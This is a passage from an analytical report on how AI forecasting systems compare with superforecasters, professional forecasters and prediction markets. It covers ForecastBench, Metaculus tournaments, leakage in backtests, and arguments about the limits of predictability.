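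Models did especially badly at judging two events together, such as the chance of both a recession and a stock-market record. The superforecasters had only been asked about single events, so Karger and colleagues combined their forecasts as if the events were independent. Even this crude method beat the best model, with a score of 0.076 against 0.130.

In the paper, models that users rated higher in general conversation also tended to forecast better, which fits the bundling argument. The ratings explained about half of the variation in forecasting scores.

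By October 2025, the best model on ForecastBench, GPT-4.5, had a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). GPT-4, released about two years earlier, scored 0.131. The public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. A straight line fitted to the models' past scores reaches the superforecasters' score in November 2026.

GPT-4.5's score was less impressive than it looked, because the model had mostly copied the market prices it was given. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. It gave the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. But models were also improving on the baseline leaderboard, where they received no market prices. Their scores on market questions there improved by 0.036 a year, more than twice as fast as on the tournament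 leaderboard.

The Institute then invited outside teams to enter. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, January 2026) reported that two of these teams had cut the gap to 0.017. The AI company xAI gave its Grok model some search and programming tools and averaged eight forecasts. Cassi, a forecasting company, built a scaffold much like Bridgewater's but used forecasts from different models. It also added a final step, in which a model reviews any result far from the market price and can change it. This step improved Cassi's score by almost 0.01, more than half of the remaining gap.

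AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* on 16 July. Cassi's system led the AI entries, and an AI system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions for the first time. The Institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill because they often need judgement about one-off events, while dataset questions reward looking up figures and past frequencies.

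The Institute's test gave Cassi a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All four are above the usual cut-off of 0.05 and so count as parity, but the three lower values give more reason to suspect a real human lead than Cassi's does.

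The Institute cautions that the ranking could change as more questions resolve. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and the statistical extrapolation that connects them to current systems becomes less reliable over time. The margins of error also overlap a great deal, so the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. The AI advantage looks firmer on dataset questions alone, where 17 submissions were above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in July, compared with only one until recently.

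### Disputes over the human baseline

Good Judgment published *Not So Fast* eight days after the parity report. The company sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial reason to doubt that software can match them. It says that AI hasn't matched superforecasters in its own client work, but admits that the sample is small.

Its main objection is that AI systems keep improving while the human score dates from July 2024. The Institute accepts this, but an old baseline doesn't necessarily favour the AI systems. If superforecasters have improved since then, perhaps by using AI, the real date of parity is later than July 2026. But if market prices have become more accurate since 2024, an AI system now has to forecast better than the superforecasters did to beat the market by the same margin, so the benchmark underrates it. Finding out which effect is larger would require a new round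 of human forecasts.

Good Judgment also describes the 2024 participants as having worked "largely alone, with minimal updating". "Largely alone" is overstated, since the exercise had a group stage. The complaint about updating is fairer, because nine days left little time for the frequent revisions that superforecasters made in the original tournaments. ForecastBench compares single rounds of forecasts, so a client who pays superforecasters to follow a question for months may get better forecasts than the benchmark measures.

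The choice of questions is harder to defend. Good Judgment pointed to two market questions that the Institute had given as examples: whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A forecaster can largely answer both from sports databases and climate records. Good Judgment would prefer to have decision-makers propose the questions and to let people and AI systems update their forecasts in public. That would be a better test for this purpose, because a ministry is more likely to need a forecast about an unfamiliar threat than about a football tournament.

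It also cites a backtest by the Financial Times on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. The system's explanations showed that it relied heavily on market trackers. Superforecasters, by contrast, gave a 100% chance of a cut in September 2025 while the market was in the low 90s, and the cut came. One such success is weak evidence, because saying 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score on that question by only 0.0064, and an equally confident mistake would have worsened it by far more.

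A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *How well can large language models predict the future?* thought it was unfair to AI to compare a single model with the median of a crowd, because crowds usually beat their individual members. This was a reasonable complaint about GPT-4.5, but it applies less to Cassi, whose system combines several models.

### What a copied price is worth

Good Judgment complained that nobody had checked whether the top systems forecast independently or just repackage market prices. A month later, the pseudonymous forum post *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 423,396 published forecasts on resolved market questions.

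Someone who copies the market price that the benchmark uses to measure difficulty has the same error as the market on every question, so their difficulty-adjusted score is zero. Adding back the average difficulty, which was 0.0769 on 11 August 2026, gives a Brier Index of (1 − √0.0769) × 100 = 72.3.

In practice a copier would do slightly worse. The benchmark measures difficulty with the price on the day forecasts are due, but the price that comes with the question is ten days older. The older price has a Brier score about 0.0076 higher, which lowers the copier's index to 70.9. The table compares that index with other scores on market questions in August.

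| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price supplied | 70.9 |
| Anyone who copies the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The Institute's own models do barely better than answering 50% to every question when they aren't given market prices. Giving them the prices improves their results by about 16 points, but they would do better still if they submitted the market price unchanged. When their forecasts differ from the market price, they are usually worse.

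Dominus then tested 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions each. Among that many entries, some will seem to beat the market by luck, so Dominus applied a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. After the correction, 442 entries were worse than the market and none was better.

The test behind the 442 figure used the adjusted score, which measures entries against the newer price rather than the one they were shown. Dominus describes the 442 as worse than the price they were shown, but a system that copied that price perfectly could be among them. In a simpler comparison, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard were at or below the 70.9 line. That share is smaller, but most entries still added nothing to the price they received.

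Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to clearly beating the market. Cassi's average error was 0.0220 below the market's (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' was 0.0173 below it (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two results need no correction, because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. That argument is reasonable for the superforecasters. But the Institute singled out Cassi because it topped this same leaderboard, partly based on the same questions, so its p-value is probably too low.

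Copying market prices would score 72.3 at most, so it can't fully explain Cassi's score. Cassi may still start from the price and adjust it, but so did the humans. All 90 market questions in the superforecasters' set came with a price, and one participant wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." The comparison between Cassi and the superforecasters is therefore fair in this respect, though both scores depend heavily on the prices traders set.

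Cassi's lead over the superforecasters is too small to be strong evidence that it forecasts better. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved, and those 57 make up half of their overall score. Based on the margins of error Dominus gives, the difference on market questions would have to be roughly 0.024 for an ordinary statistical test to detect it, and the observed difference is 0.0047. Even a real gap as large as the one between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025 could go undetected.

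The published index can also mislead anyone who compares different months. On market questions, the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed. The average difficulty of the question pool had risen by 37%, which lowered every index, so the fall isn't evidence about their skill. They did lose their lead over the best AI system in those months, as that system's index was only 75.8 in April.

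Dominus checked whether the adjustment favours one side. Forecasters do better against the market on questions where the market forecast is uncertain, so a set with many such questions could help whoever answered it. Correcting for this moved the superforecasters' result only from −0.0173 to −0.0179, so the mix of questions doesn't explain why they were level with Cassi.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the company Vaticinus, finds across 25 ForecastBench rounds that leading models add almost no information to the price of an active market and that larger models do no better, while superforecasters add at least ten times as much. The superforecaster figure comes from the same single round. The preprint also predates the July report, so it is weak evidence about the best current systems.

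For lead time, dependence on market prices matters most when a question has no market. A government that wants to know how likely a new kind of AI-assisted attack is will often find no active market on it. ForecastBench's market scores then overstate the help the government can expect from AI forecasters, because every forecaster on the tournament leaderboard started with a market price, which the government doesn't have.

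### Backtests and leaked answers

In a backtest, developers ask a model about events that have already happened while withholding later information. They don't have to wait 50 days to find out whether a change to their software worked, so they can try many designs in a day and run them all on the same questions.

In tests on past events, later information may still reach the model. Paleka and colleagues argue that such leaks take many forms and make the results hard to trust. They also doubt that success on a test set necessarily carries over to real forecasting, and warn against concluding too quickly that AI has matched people.

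The model may have learned the outcome in training, especially if its developer's stated cut-off date is wrong. It may also find the outcome by searching. An editor can replace the text of a football match preview with the final score but keep the page's address and original date, so a search limited to pages from before the match still returns the score. Even an unchanged page can hint at the outcome, because a search engine may now rank it highly due to later events.

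Even a little leakage could decide a contest as close as the one between superforecasters and the Bridgewater system described earlier. Alur and colleagues say the system is statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench. According to the review *AI forecasting in 2026*, it scored 0.108 on two ForecastBench rounds that had already resolved, against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median. Knowing the answer to about one question in 37 would be enough to lower an average error of 0.111 to 0.108. This doesn't show that any answers leaked, but the result can't rule out a small human lead. The review doesn't treat the result as conclusive and calls for live tests.

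The same review discusses an earlier backtest on 177 Metaculus questions, in which an AI system scored 0.0934 and the human crowd 0.0952. The AI led only after Platt scaling, the correction that moves forecasts away from 50%, which was not applied to the crowd's forecasts. Without it, the AI scored 0.0999. Danny Halawi, one of the creators of ForecastBench, could not reproduce the result when he informally tried other questions. Misdated search results may also have given the system some of the answers.

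### Replaying old evidence

Two benchmarks from late 2026 try to prevent leaks while keeping the speed of backtests. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) record what search engines return while a question is still open. Starting on 14 September 2026, they collected results from four search services every two days for 150 questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, another prediction market. Once the outcomes were known, models could read the stored pages in order, as if forecasting live. The stored pages include nothing written later, and the benchmark hides market prices so that models can't copy them.

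To measure how much an ordinary backtest leaks, Tao and colleagues repeated some of the searches for 60 questions after the outcomes were known, using the search services' date filters. The filtered results effectively revealed the outcome for 92% of the questions on one service, 60% on another and 43% on a third. The fourth service had no suitable filter. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.224 using pages saved before the event, but 0.080 using filtered results from the service that leaked most (lower is better). A developer who saw only the second score would think the model was far more accurate than the market.

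Every model did worse than the market when given the stored pages. At the last collection before each event, the market's Brier score was 0.176, and the models' scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.244. Without any pages, no model beat a constant forecast of 50%. Tao and colleagues deliberately made the questions hard by leaving out markets with prices below 10% or above 90%. They ran most of the experiments on mid-range models, so the results don't set an upper limit for the best systems of 2026.

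The combined forecast of the four main models was as well calibrated as the market but only about half as good at separating events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Where models trailed the market badly, missing information explained nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading did. For example, one album had first-week sales of 61,000. Traders had been almost sure that it would sell more than 50,000, but every search service found only projections of 46,000 or less.

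Misreading could still lead to large errors. Panama Canal rules allowed at most 226 ships in a week, and one question asked whether more than 225 would pass. All four models read about the limit, but three put the chance between 43% and 60%, while the market probability was 6%.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) describes a benchmark in which models do their own research. It treats 1 July 2026 as the current date and has 287 questions about later events. A model can search 20 million news pages that a web archive had captured before that date. It can also search the live web, but a second model first reads each page and withholds it if it contains later information or its timing is unclear. The second model doesn't see the question, so it can't favour pages that point to the right answer. It withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages.

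Research improved the scores of all eight models, and on 54 questions with a matching Polymarket price, the best three scored slightly better than the market. Models that read more tended to improve more. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate model without research, but with research it opened less than one page per question on average and improved by only 2.4 points on the Brier Index. The best models reached only 57 to 58 on the full set, and on about a quarter of the questions the models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%.

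The two benchmarks give different results about the market, probably in part because they test different things. In ForecastGym, all models read pages that a fixed procedure had collected, so skill at searching gives no advantage. Wang and colleagues test searching as well, and include stronger models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Their result is also less certain, because it covers only 54 market questions, the reviewer may have missed a few pages that revealed outcomes, and some of the questions were written when the outcomes were already visible.

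## Tournaments between AI systems and professional forecasters

ForecastBench's more recent scores were 68.8 for the best AI systems and 68.9 for superforecasters, but the AI systems answered questions in 2026 and the superforecasters answered different questions in 2024. The economist Tim Harford (2026) puts this first in a long list of caveats to the scores in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*

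Metaculus, a website where people post forecasts and build track records, runs a contest that avoids this problem. AI systems, which it calls bots, answer the same questions at the same time as its Pro Forecasters. The Pros were far ahead in the second quarter of 2025. In 2026 they have stayed ahead, but by margins too small to distinguish from luck.

### How a season works

The series began in the third quarter of 2024 as AI Benchmarking, and Metaculus renamed it FutureEval in February 2026. The fullest account of the design is Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, which covers the season from 7 January to 15 April 2026.

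That season had 297 scored questions about events due by the end of May, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. People outside Metaculus built 111 of the 173 bots and competed for $50,000 in prizes. Metaculus ran the rest, using the same prompt with different models. A new question opened every two hours, day and night, and the bots had 90 minutes to answer it.

Metaculus also gave a random third of the questions to ten Pros, whom it picks for their accuracy on the site and their clear explanations. The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered during the last 90 minutes of those three days, so they had much less time but could use the latest news.

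Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts, so no bot could copy them. It also didn't supply betting-market prices, although a bot that searched the web might still find a market on the same event. ForecastBench does include the market price with the question, as Dominus pointed out.

The main comparison is between a team of the ten Pros and a team of the ten best bots. Metaculus picks the bot team by ranking all the bots on the questions that the Pros did not answer, so a bot can't get onto the team through lucky guesses on the questions used in the comparison. A team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities on yes-or-no questions and the average of their probability distributions on numeric questions.

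### Peer and head-to-head scores

The head-to-head score compares the two teams on one question:

H = 100 × ln(b / p)

where b is the probability that the bot team gave to what actually happened, and p is the probability that the Pro team gave to it. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. Suppose the bots put the chance of an event at 60% and the Pros put it at 70%. If the event happens, the bot team scores 100 × ln(0.6/0.7) = −15.4. If it doesn't, the bots gave 40% to the actual outcome and the Pros gave 30%, so the bot team scores +28.8.

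An average of −20 means the bot team typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, for example 49% instead of 60%. An average of −1.25 means about 1% less.

This score penalizes confident mistakes far more than the Brier score does. If the bots give a 1% chance to an event that happens and the Pros give it 10%, the bot team loses 230 points. Over 99 questions, that one mistake would lower the average by 2.3 points, which is more than the gap between the teams in spring 2026.

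The peer score similarly compares each individual forecaster with everyone else who answered the question. Zero means average accuracy for that group, so scoring 15 points against weak bots takes less skill than scoring 15 points against Pros.

### Six seasons of results

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | Significant lead for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | Yes |
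| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 | No |

The Pros' lead is significant when the whole interval lies below zero. The clearest case was the second quarter of 2025, for which Metaculus reported a p-value of 0.00001. For summer 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935, which is far from significant. The summer interval in the table is estimated from that p-value. The spring p-value of 0.247 comes from a one-sided test of whether the Pros were better, and the comparable two-sided figure is about 0.49.

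Neither 2026 result shows that the teams were equally good, and Metaculus warns against calling the spring result a tie. The summer interval is consistent with a true Pro lead of more than 6 points, or a bot lead of about the same size. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but its interval is wider, so it rules out less. Wilson finds no significant change between the two seasons (p = 0.784). Based on how much the scores varied between questions in spring, it would take about 850 questions to distinguish a true gap of 1.25 points from zero, which is more than eight seasons at the present size.

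The evidence that bots have improved since 2025 is much stronger, because the intervals for the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 don't overlap. The two teams also disagreed less, as the standard deviation of the scores on individual questions fell from about 42 points to about 18. The improvement wasn't predictable from the first four seasons, which had no clear trend and ended with the bots' two worst scores. The series has no Pro comparison for the second half of 2025, so it's unclear whether the bots improved suddenly or gradually between mid-2025 and early 2026.

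If "useful" means parity with Pros on short-range questions, then S, the date of useful skill, is no later than the spring 2026 season, a few months earlier than ForecastBench suggests. But *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), which contains the spring analysis, didn't come out until 2 September. A ministry that wanted this evidence before adopting an AI forecaster would have waited more than four months after the season closed, and that delay adds to U, the uptake time.

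### Where the bots gained and lost points in spring

The Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the 99 shared questions. If each team were equally likely to win any question, a split this lopsided would happen only about one time in a hundred. The average score was still close to zero because the Pros were usually only a little more accurate, while many of the bots' wins were by larger margins and made up most of the difference. Which team a decision-maker should prefer depends on how much harm an occasional large error would do.

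Results also differed by type of question. The shared set had 63 yes-or-no questions, 27 numeric ones and 9 multiple-choice ones.

| Type of question | Bot team's score, Q2 2025 | Bot team's score, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | −14.8 | −2.51 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.02 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.47 |

Metaculus advises readers not to give these figures much weight because the samples are small. Numeric questions had also given bots an advantage unrelated to foresight. When the answer could only be a whole number, such as a count of aircraft deliveries, some bots put all their probability on whole numbers. People had to draw their forecasts by clicking on a screen and couldn't easily do the same. Metaculus changed the format of such questions when it discovered this.

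Bots may still have an advantage in forecasting numbers. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a summer 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that a bot from the forecasting company Preseen beat every human in Market Pulse, a Metaculus tournament about finance. The post's overall guess is that bots are very slightly better than the best human forecasters on finance questions and very slightly worse on everything else.

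### Individuals against teams

Metaculus also ranked individual Pros and bots together on the shared questions. In spring, Pros took the top nine places, and the best Pro averaged 25.3 peer points. The best bot, GreeneiBot2, came tenth with 20.5, and a second bot also finished ahead of the last of the ten Pros. In summer the Pros still took the top four places, but only six of the top ten.

These rankings are weaker evidence than the team scores. Most leading competitors had intervals 12 or more points wide, and with so many entrants, some will rank too high or too low by chance. Metaculus ranks by total points, which also penalises bots that miss questions. Preseen-Chestnut had the fifth-highest average among the top 20 in spring but finished 15th because it answered only 71 questions.

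Although nine Pros beat every bot, the two teams finished almost level, partly because teamwork helped the bots. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The Pros probably gained less from the median because they had already read and discussed one another's forecasts, so each person's answer included some of what the others knew.

Adding more bots eventually made the team worse. In spring, performance began to fall at about ten bots and levelled off at around fifty. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the best ten.

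Combining forecasts works when the forecasters are skilled and make different mistakes, because their errors partly cancel out. Most of the additional bots were less skilled, and many shared a model or a prompt, so they probably tended to make the same mistakes. Taking the median limits the effect of a few bad forecasts, but it doesn't help when most of the forecasts are mediocre. Suppose the ten best bots put an event at 90% and the other 264 put it at 70%. The median is 70%, and if the event happens, the full team scores 25 points less than the ten best would have alone.

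So the parity result applies to ten bots that had already done well on about 200 other questions. Someone who combined ten forecasting tools without knowing their records could do much worse. Good bots needn't come from large companies, since hobbyists built seven of the ten best in the spring tournament. Ready-made models given a single prompt had fallen behind by then. The best of Metaculus' own bots, which worked this way, came 18th.

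### The Metaculus Cup

In a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup, people and bots compete as individuals on about fifty questions a season. People took the top two places in the spring 2026 Cup, and Preseen's AI came third. Forecasters on Metaculus then gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup, and a 95% chance that one would win a Cup before 2030.

On 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, a bot called laertes led with 661 points. Two people came next, benshindel with 621 and another with 588, followed by the bots cassi with 557 and manticAI with 533. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports these scores and counts five bots in the top ten. In November, Alexander cited the Cup as evidence that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions.

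The Cup's results alone aren't enough to show that bots beat human forecasters, because with about fifty questions, luck has a large effect on the rankings. Only two people and two bots from the spring top ten were also in the top ten early in the summer Cup, and Preseen-Chestnut had dropped to 40th. FutureEval compares teams and has about twice as many shared questions. In its summer results, which Wilson published twelve days after Alexander's post, the Pros were still very slightly ahead.

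A bot's rank also depends on which people it is compared with. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by Metaculus, reports that one of the company's simple bots came 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring Cup, which puts it in the top 3%. But most of those people skipped many of the questions. Among the 54 forecasters who answered more than three-quarters of them, the bot also ranked 33rd, which is below the middle.

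### De Neufville's change of mind

Robert de Neufville, who writes a newsletter about forecasting, argued in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026, he thought they were close. Both views fit the FutureEval results at the time, since the bots trailed by 20 points in mid-2025 and by about one in spring 2026.

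De Neufville had doubted that language models could produce new insights at the edge of human knowledge, but he changed his mind after they solved important open problems in mathematics. He also came to think that intuitive judgement matters less in forecasting than he had believed. People often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, whereas an AI system can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic documents published by Ethiopia's election board. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels.

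De Neufville still sees weaknesses in the bots, which can't open some web pages, sometimes misapply probability or rely too heavily on their own reasoning, and miss connections that other forecasters would make. He works with Preseen, so he has an interest in the success of AI forecasting, but he also calls the recent tournaments closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head contests.

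He also says that leading forecasters already use AI to find information and add to their own analysis. If the Pros do this too, FutureEval partly compares bots working alone with people who have AI help. A near-tie would then mean that adding an expert human improves accuracy very little on questions like these. ForecastBench can't test this because its 2024 forecasts predate the current tools.

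### Short questions and small samples

FutureEval's questions have to resolve by the end of each season, so its spring questions covered events less than five months away. Like ForecastBench so far, it provides little evidence about forecasts several years ahead. A bot's speed at research may help less with questions that far ahead, because they may have few past cases to count and no recent news that settles the answer.

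The questions covered 17 categories, including AI, pandemics and nuclear risks. An even split of the 99 shared questions would have put about six in each category. A bot team could therefore match the Pros overall but do much worse on biosecurity without anyone being able to tell from one season's scores.

Peer and head-to-head scores also measure only relative accuracy, so two teams that both forecast badly can still tie. Harford makes a similar point about ForecastBench, where the best people and the best AI systems both score about 69, which is closer to guesswork (50) than to perfect foresight (100).

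Comparing forecasters on rare disasters takes even larger samples. In the earlier example, an event has a true chance of 5%, and one forecaster says 5% while another says 1%. Metaculus's scoring rule separates them with fewer questions than the Brier score does, but the gap between their scores would still take about 300 independent questions to reach twice its standard error. That is three times as many as the Pros answered in spring, and all would have to be about similarly rare events.

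## Prediction markets and the limits of predictability

On short-range public questions, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. How much better they can get depends on how predictable the world is. If the best people are already close to the limit, useful AI forecasting has arrived early, which leaves more time to use it before dangerous capabilities arrive, but better models will add little accuracy. A government that finds today's forecasts too vague to act on would then gain little by waiting for better ones. If the limit is far off, much sharper forecasts are possible, but AI may not produce them until after dangerous capabilities arrive.

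### The case for a low ceiling

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject viewing it as a potential superintelligence. They predict, as quoted by Astral Codex Ten, that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly teams of humans with simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They think human forecasters are already near the limit set by "irreducible error", unlike in chess, where human limitations left AI a lot of room to improve.

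Their wording is ambiguous. Anyone can dismiss a small AI lead as not meaningful, and a team whose automated tools included an AI forecaster would be very unlikely to do much worse than the AI.

Irreducible error is the error that remains when a forecaster knows everything that anyone could know in advance. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 bills an 80% chance of passing, and 80 of them pass, for a Brier score of 0.16. If every bill really had an 80% chance, because the votes depended on illnesses, delayed trains and last-minute changes of mind, nobody could expect to score better. But perhaps the legislators had made up their minds long before, so that 80 bills were certain to pass and 20 were certain to fail. Someone who knew which bills were which would then score a perfect 0. The forecaster's record is the same in both cases, so it can't show how much room for improvement is left.

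An indirect test is to see whether much more information brings much more accuracy. Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction Without Markets*, compared betting and prediction markets with simple formulas on more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and 97 films. Their football formula was

chance of a home win = 0.58 + (H − V) / 2

where 0.58 is how often home teams win in general, and H and V are the shares of their last 16 games that the home team and the visitors won. If the home team won 12 of its last 16 and the visitors won 8, the formula gives 0.58 + (0.75 − 0.50)/2, or about 70%. It ignores injuries, weather and everything else that gamblers study.

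The formula's typical error in predicting the final margin was 13.7 points. The Las Vegas market's was 13.3, only 3% better, although Nevada gamblers bet more than $1.1 billion on football in 2008. For films, a formula using the numbers of cinema screens and web searches came within 6% of the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a play-money market. Two or three facts provided nearly all the predictive power, which led Goel and colleagues to suggest that prediction may have severe limits. Daniel Reeves now uses the study to argue that AI forecasters will level off at about human level or slightly above.

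The study measures how close markets and formulas are to each other. Both could be missing the same things, so this doesn't show how close either is to the limit of predictability.

### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander replies to Reeves in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026). He gives about 70–30 odds that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters.

He argues that the 3% and 6% figures may mislead because their apparent size depends on the comparison. A formula that knows only the home advantage has a typical error of 14.5 points. Adding the two teams' records removes 0.8 of a point, and switching to the market removes another 0.4. The market's extra knowledge is therefore worth half as much as knowing which teams are playing and how good they have been. (Alexander calls these percentage points, but they are points on the scoreboard. The ratio is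 right either way.)

This reply works less well for films. Predicting average takings for every film gave an error of 1.90 on the study's logarithmic scale. Using the number of screens and searches reduced the error to 0.69, and the market's error was 0.65. The market's further improvement was about 3% of the improvement from using screens and searches.

Alexander also points out that sports leagues try to keep games unpredictable, for example by capping salaries so that no team can buy all the best players. World politics has no such rules. In the football study, the markets' Brier score was about 0.04 better than answering 50% every time, while Metaculus' Pro Forecasters beat that baseline by 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions. Goel and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection by separately analyzing games between a winning team and a losing one. In those games, the two markets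 had errors of 13.0 and 13.2 points and the formula 13.5, so the markets' advantage was still small. The Metaculus figure shows that geopolitics is more predictable than football, but not how much geopolitical forecasts could still improve.

Some questions may have almost no irreducible error. Alexander's example is whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050, which someone who fully understood AI and economics might answer with near certainty. If that's right, the ceiling on forecasting accuracy could be unusually high for some of the questions that matter most for AI policy. But the answer to the jobs question may also depend on laws nobody has yet proposed.

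Alexander then estimates how large AI's eventual advantage could be. He uses a scale on which GPT-4 scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The best AI forecaster scores about 30, professional superforecasters 35, and Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters, 40 to 50. Each row of the table assumes that AI's final lead over the best people will match a gap seen elsewhere. The third column shows the average probability such an AI would give to events that happened after the market had put them at 50%.

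| AI's final lead is as large as the gap between | AI's highest score | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Simple formulas and markets in the 2010 study | 56 | 54% |
| Professional superforecasters and Samotsvety | 65 | 56% |
| The best human chess players and near-perfect play | 85 | 62% |

These gains of 4 to 12 percentage points are more useful than they sound. A calibrated forecaster could average 54% by sorting the market's toss-ups into two equal groups, with events happening 64% of the time in one and 36% in the other. To average 62%, the rates would have to be about 74% and 26%. A foreign minister would probably treat a 74% chance of war very differently from a 26% chance.

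These estimates are rough. Alexander did some of the arithmetic with AI help, and calls the record behind Samotsvety's score something of an advertisement. The first two rows also assume that the next advance will be as large as an earlier one, but Goel and colleagues found that each addition of information helped much less than the one before. The chess comparison is limited because chess involves no chance, so perfect play is possible in principle. The gap between people and the best possible forecasts may differ in size from the gap between people and perfect chess.

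If a high ceiling exists, AI may take years to reach it. In July, Astral Codex Ten reported that AI forecasters were gaining about 0.9 points a month on this scale. At that rate, the best system would take nearly two and a half years to climb from 30 to 56, and about five years to reach 85. If forecasts become useful only when they are well beyond human accuracy, then S, the date of useful skill, would fall in late 2028 or later, unless progress speeds up.

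The recent results showing parity fit both views, since both allow AI to reach the human level. A clear and lasting AI lead over good human teams would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Alexander expects a good indication by about mid-2027 and a decisive answer a year later.

### How accurate market prices are

Prediction markets offer another way to look for the limit of predictability. If someone can reliably forecast more accurately than market prices, those prices are not at the limit.

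In October 2026, *PNAS* published the largest test of these prices so far, by Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues, led by Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University. They studied 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering ten years and twelve subject areas. Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026) quotes their main finding, that events with a forecast of p% happened about p% of the time. The forecasts were already calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life. After that, they became more accurate mainly because traders got better at separating events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

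According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the same study found that the platforms overestimated the probability of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated it for events involving elections. Conflict and technology are two areas where a government worried about AI would most want good forecasts.

Fear may explain some of the overestimates. The epidemiologist Bill Hanage suggests in Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* that anxiety since Covid-19 may affect how people trade on pandemics.

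An AI system could automatically correct a known bias in market prices, but this would improve its Brier score very little. Suppose events priced at 30% happen only 25% of the time. Changing those forecasts to 25% improves their average score by (0.30 − 0.25)², or 0.0025. The correction also has to suit the question. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analysed 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that calibration varies with the subject and the time left before the outcome.

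Larger gains would have to come from better sorting, which calibration doesn't measure. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, raises this objection to the enthusiasm for the *PNAS* study and instead compares the markets' Brier scores with those of other forecasts. The markets consistently outperformed all of these except bookmakers' odds on sport.

Decker also tested whether more money makes prices more accurate. Large markets may attract money because they are easy or hard to forecast, so comparing them with small ones is weak evidence of what the money does. Decker instead studied the effect of unexpected winnings from earlier bets. People who win a bet tend to spend the money on subjects they already trade, so a surprising election result might send extra money into New York weather markets if the winners also trade those. Extra money of this kind made no difference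 to accuracy in the short run. Decker thinks the prospect of larger markets could still lead traders to invest in better methods over time.

*Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) reports results that fit this. Hypermind is a much smaller market, with about a million trades in twelve years, and the figures come from the company itself. Together with Decker's result, they suggest that traders already use most of the information that is easy to find. A system that does more laborious research might still add new information.

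### Interest rates and elections

In the Financial Times backtest on Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, an AI system only matched the market. Good Judgment quotes the newspaper's conclusion that the system can't yet identify where the market is wrong.

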